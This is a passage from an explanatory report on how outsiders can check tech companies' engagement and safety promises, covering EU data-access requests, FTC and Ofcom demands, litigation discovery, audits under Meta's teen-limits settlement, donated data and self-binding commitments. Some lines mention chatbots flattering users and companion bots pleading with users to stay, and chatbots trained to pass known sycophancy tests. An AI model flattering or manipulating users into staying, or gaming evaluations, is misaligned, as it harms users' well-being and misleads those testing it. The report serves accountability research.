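Like the earlier audits, these tests can miss flattery that builds up over months and versions of the chatbot that only other users see. A company that knows the test questions in advance can also train its chatbot to do well on them, so testers should keep some questions secret. Even when a chatbot gives good replies, the tests don't measure whether people use it less.

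### Requests for data in Europe

Since October 2025, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has let academics request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) say that applicants must belong to a research institution, publish their results free of charge, and study either systemic risks or what companies do to reduce them. A study of time limits for teenagers should qualify, and the EU's detailed rules list A/B test results among the data researchers can request.

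Getting data this way has been slow. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data about political content, submitted on the day the application portal opened. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator rejected it on five of seven grounds. The regulator found that the team hadn't adequately justified its choice of data and dates or shown that its security was adequate. The team also hadn't proved that its members, who worked full-time at two universities, were eligible, because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision.

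Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and defend strict safeguards for sensitive data. They mainly advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and get help from their university's lawyers and security staff, which favors large institutions. Even after a regulator approves a request, the company can ask for changes to it, and the two sides may go to mediation.

By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for Big Tech data, but none had obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only a request for access.

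The same law will soon apply to ChatGPT. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Those duties include assessing risks to users' mental well-being, paying for independent audits and giving vetted researchers access to data.

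It isn't clear whether the duties cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations don't involve a web search. They argue that ordinary chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers may get data on how ChatGPT cites newspapers but not on how long lonely people talk to it.

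### What regulators can demand

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they run companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The FTC can compel answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but the public may not see them for years. Its similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 led to a public report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

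The FTC can also act against deceptive claims. In 2016, the maker of the brain-training program Lumosity paid $2 million to settle charges that it had advertised mental benefits without adequate evidence. A company that says its reminder cuts use by 20% likewise needs a study to support the figure. This gives cautious companies a reason to make vaguer claims that are hard to disprove, such as that a reminder "supports healthy habits". OpenAI's statement that it doesn't optimize for time spent is more specific, so the FTC could test it against internal records.

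The British regulator Ofcom demanded figures from Meta, TikTok and X in February 2026, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Ofcom asked for figures on content rather than time limits, but the ruling makes it harder for a platform to refuse its requests.

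British academics have no comparable power. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether Meta's new limits for teenagers work. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

### What lawsuits have revealed

Most of what the public knows about launch criteria comes from lawsuits. In discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents, which is how the states learned how few teenagers used Instagram's break reminder. The states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, according to the privacy group EPIC.

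Discovery can also expose disputes about basic numbers. In February 2026, a judge ordered Meta to provide updated figures on time spent after the states argued that it had skewed the original figures downward, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL*. The order is a good reason not to rely on a company's own summary of its data, though it doesn't prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

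Legal discovery comes years after a launch, and only when someone sues. Lawyers choose which documents to quote, and judges may seal the rest. The public saw TikTok's test result early only by accident. A settlement can also end the process before a jury weighs the evidence.

### What auditors can see

An auditor can look at internal data without waiting for a lawsuit, but the value of an audit depends on what the auditor is required to examine. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the European audits compare platforms with the Digital Services Act's requirements and don't show whether users are safe. Companies can also ignore what an auditor finds. Pornhub's auditor has found it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, and it still refuses to verify ages across its site.

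Outside reviewers can also miss serious problems. Under a 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy program. In 2017, the accounting firm PwC reported that the program was working effectively. Its review covered a period in which Facebook had discovered that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica held Facebook users' data. The FTC later fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the settlement.

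Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states creates a more promising audit. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) details the terms. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can loosen. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use.

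The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and staff messages, except for legally privileged material, and must publish a summary of each final report. Meta must provide data on how the interruptions perform, with separate results for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and those who average at least 90. Swift (2026) notes that New Mexico, which won its own court order against Meta that month, could not get an auditor.

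The audit still falls short of the test described above because the terms PPC Land reports don't require a holdout group. The results for heavy users could also mislead the auditor if Meta identifies those users by their average use after the interruptions begin, because teenagers who cut back the most would drop out of the group. The auditor and the states can fix this by specifying in the work plan that the averages come from before the launch.

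The settlement also forbids Meta from making misleading claims about how well its teen safety features work, but the audit does not cover that rule. The states can enforce the rule only if a majority of a six-office committee agrees, and they must first give Meta 30 days' notice.

Florida and Texas hadn't joined the settlement when the judge approved it, so they might provide the missing comparison group. If Meta applies the limits only where it has to, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' use in Florida with changes in Georgia and Alabama after the limits start there. The deadline for that is late February 2027. A two-hour limit that holds should have a much larger effect than 1.5 minutes, so the study wouldn't need 56,000 people per group. Differences between the states would still add uncertainty.

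### Data that users donate

Researchers could run that comparison with data from teenagers' own phones, if the teenagers and their parents agreed. People can already download their records from many platforms and share them with researchers. For a 2024 paper, Zannettou and colleagues collected the TikTok histories of 347 people this way, covering 9.2 million videos. They found that average daily use rose the longer people had been on the app.

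Donated data don't depend on what the company chooses to publish, and phone records can show whether someone left Instagram only to open TikTok. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the company still decides what data users can download. Hundreds of volunteers are also too few to detect small effects.

Meta says it will share data from consenting users with a new independent research foundation, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the signed settlement, so the states may not be able to force Meta to create it.

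### How a company could bind itself

A company that wants outsiders to believe its promise can give someone else the power to enforce it. Meta has now done this, though only after a trial had begun. A court can enforce its time limits for five years and most of its other duties for ten.

The settlement also deals with the problem that a company loses users if it restrains itself alone. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent duties, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app, with a two-hour cap across its apps, and the overnight block grows from six hours to nine. The states can collect about $5 billion more from Meta if its rivals also meet financial conditions, so they have a strong reason to pursue the other companies.

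In the EU, a platform can avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. TikTok did this in August 2024, when it promised to permanently withdraw from the EU a program that rewarded people for watching videos on its TikTok Lite app. Outsiders can easily check that promise, because a rewards program only works if users know about it.

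Without a regulator, a company could publish its launch rules. A chatbot provider might promise to reject any update that raises its sycophancy score, even if more users return. Employees could then point to the rule when a manager wanted an exception. But the company can rewrite the rule. OpenAI publishes rules for releasing models with dangerous capabilities, and in April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

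An outside body with a veto would be harder to get around, provided the company couldn't abolish it. Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies from 2009, but the result was binding only if 30% of users took part. In 2012 it proposed ending the votes. About 88% of the roughly 670,000 people who voted opposed this, but Facebook had a billion users, so a binding result needed 300 million votes. The company ended the system. Meta's Oversight Board has survived longer and can overrule the company on individual posts, but it has no veto over notifications, feed design or time limits.

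A company could tie executive pay to something other than growth. After serious security failures, Microsoft began basing part of its senior executives' bonuses on security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus in 2024 and received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. Shareholders can read about such changes in public filings. A chatbot company could base bonuses on sycophancy scores from an outside tester, since it could easily inflate a well-being score that it calculated itself. The bonuses would also have to be large enough to offset the incentive from shares that gain value when use grows.

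Users could enforce a promise themselves if the company put it in their contract. Meta's settlement gives them no such right, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Damages can be hard to win even when a company has clearly failed in its duty to a customer. Graham Calvert asked the bookmaker William Hill to stop taking his telephone bets, but it let him continue and he lost about £2 million. In 2008, the English High Court found that William Hill had failed in a duty to him, but awarded him nothing because he would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway.

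With a fixed refund, users wouldn't have to prove what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a chatbot provider promised every subscriber a free month if more than 1% of an independent tester's conversations included its companion pleading with the user to stay. With a million subscribers paying $20 a month, exceeding that limit would cost the provider $20 million. This wouldn't work for a promise not to optimize for time spent unless the tester could also inspect the company's experiments.
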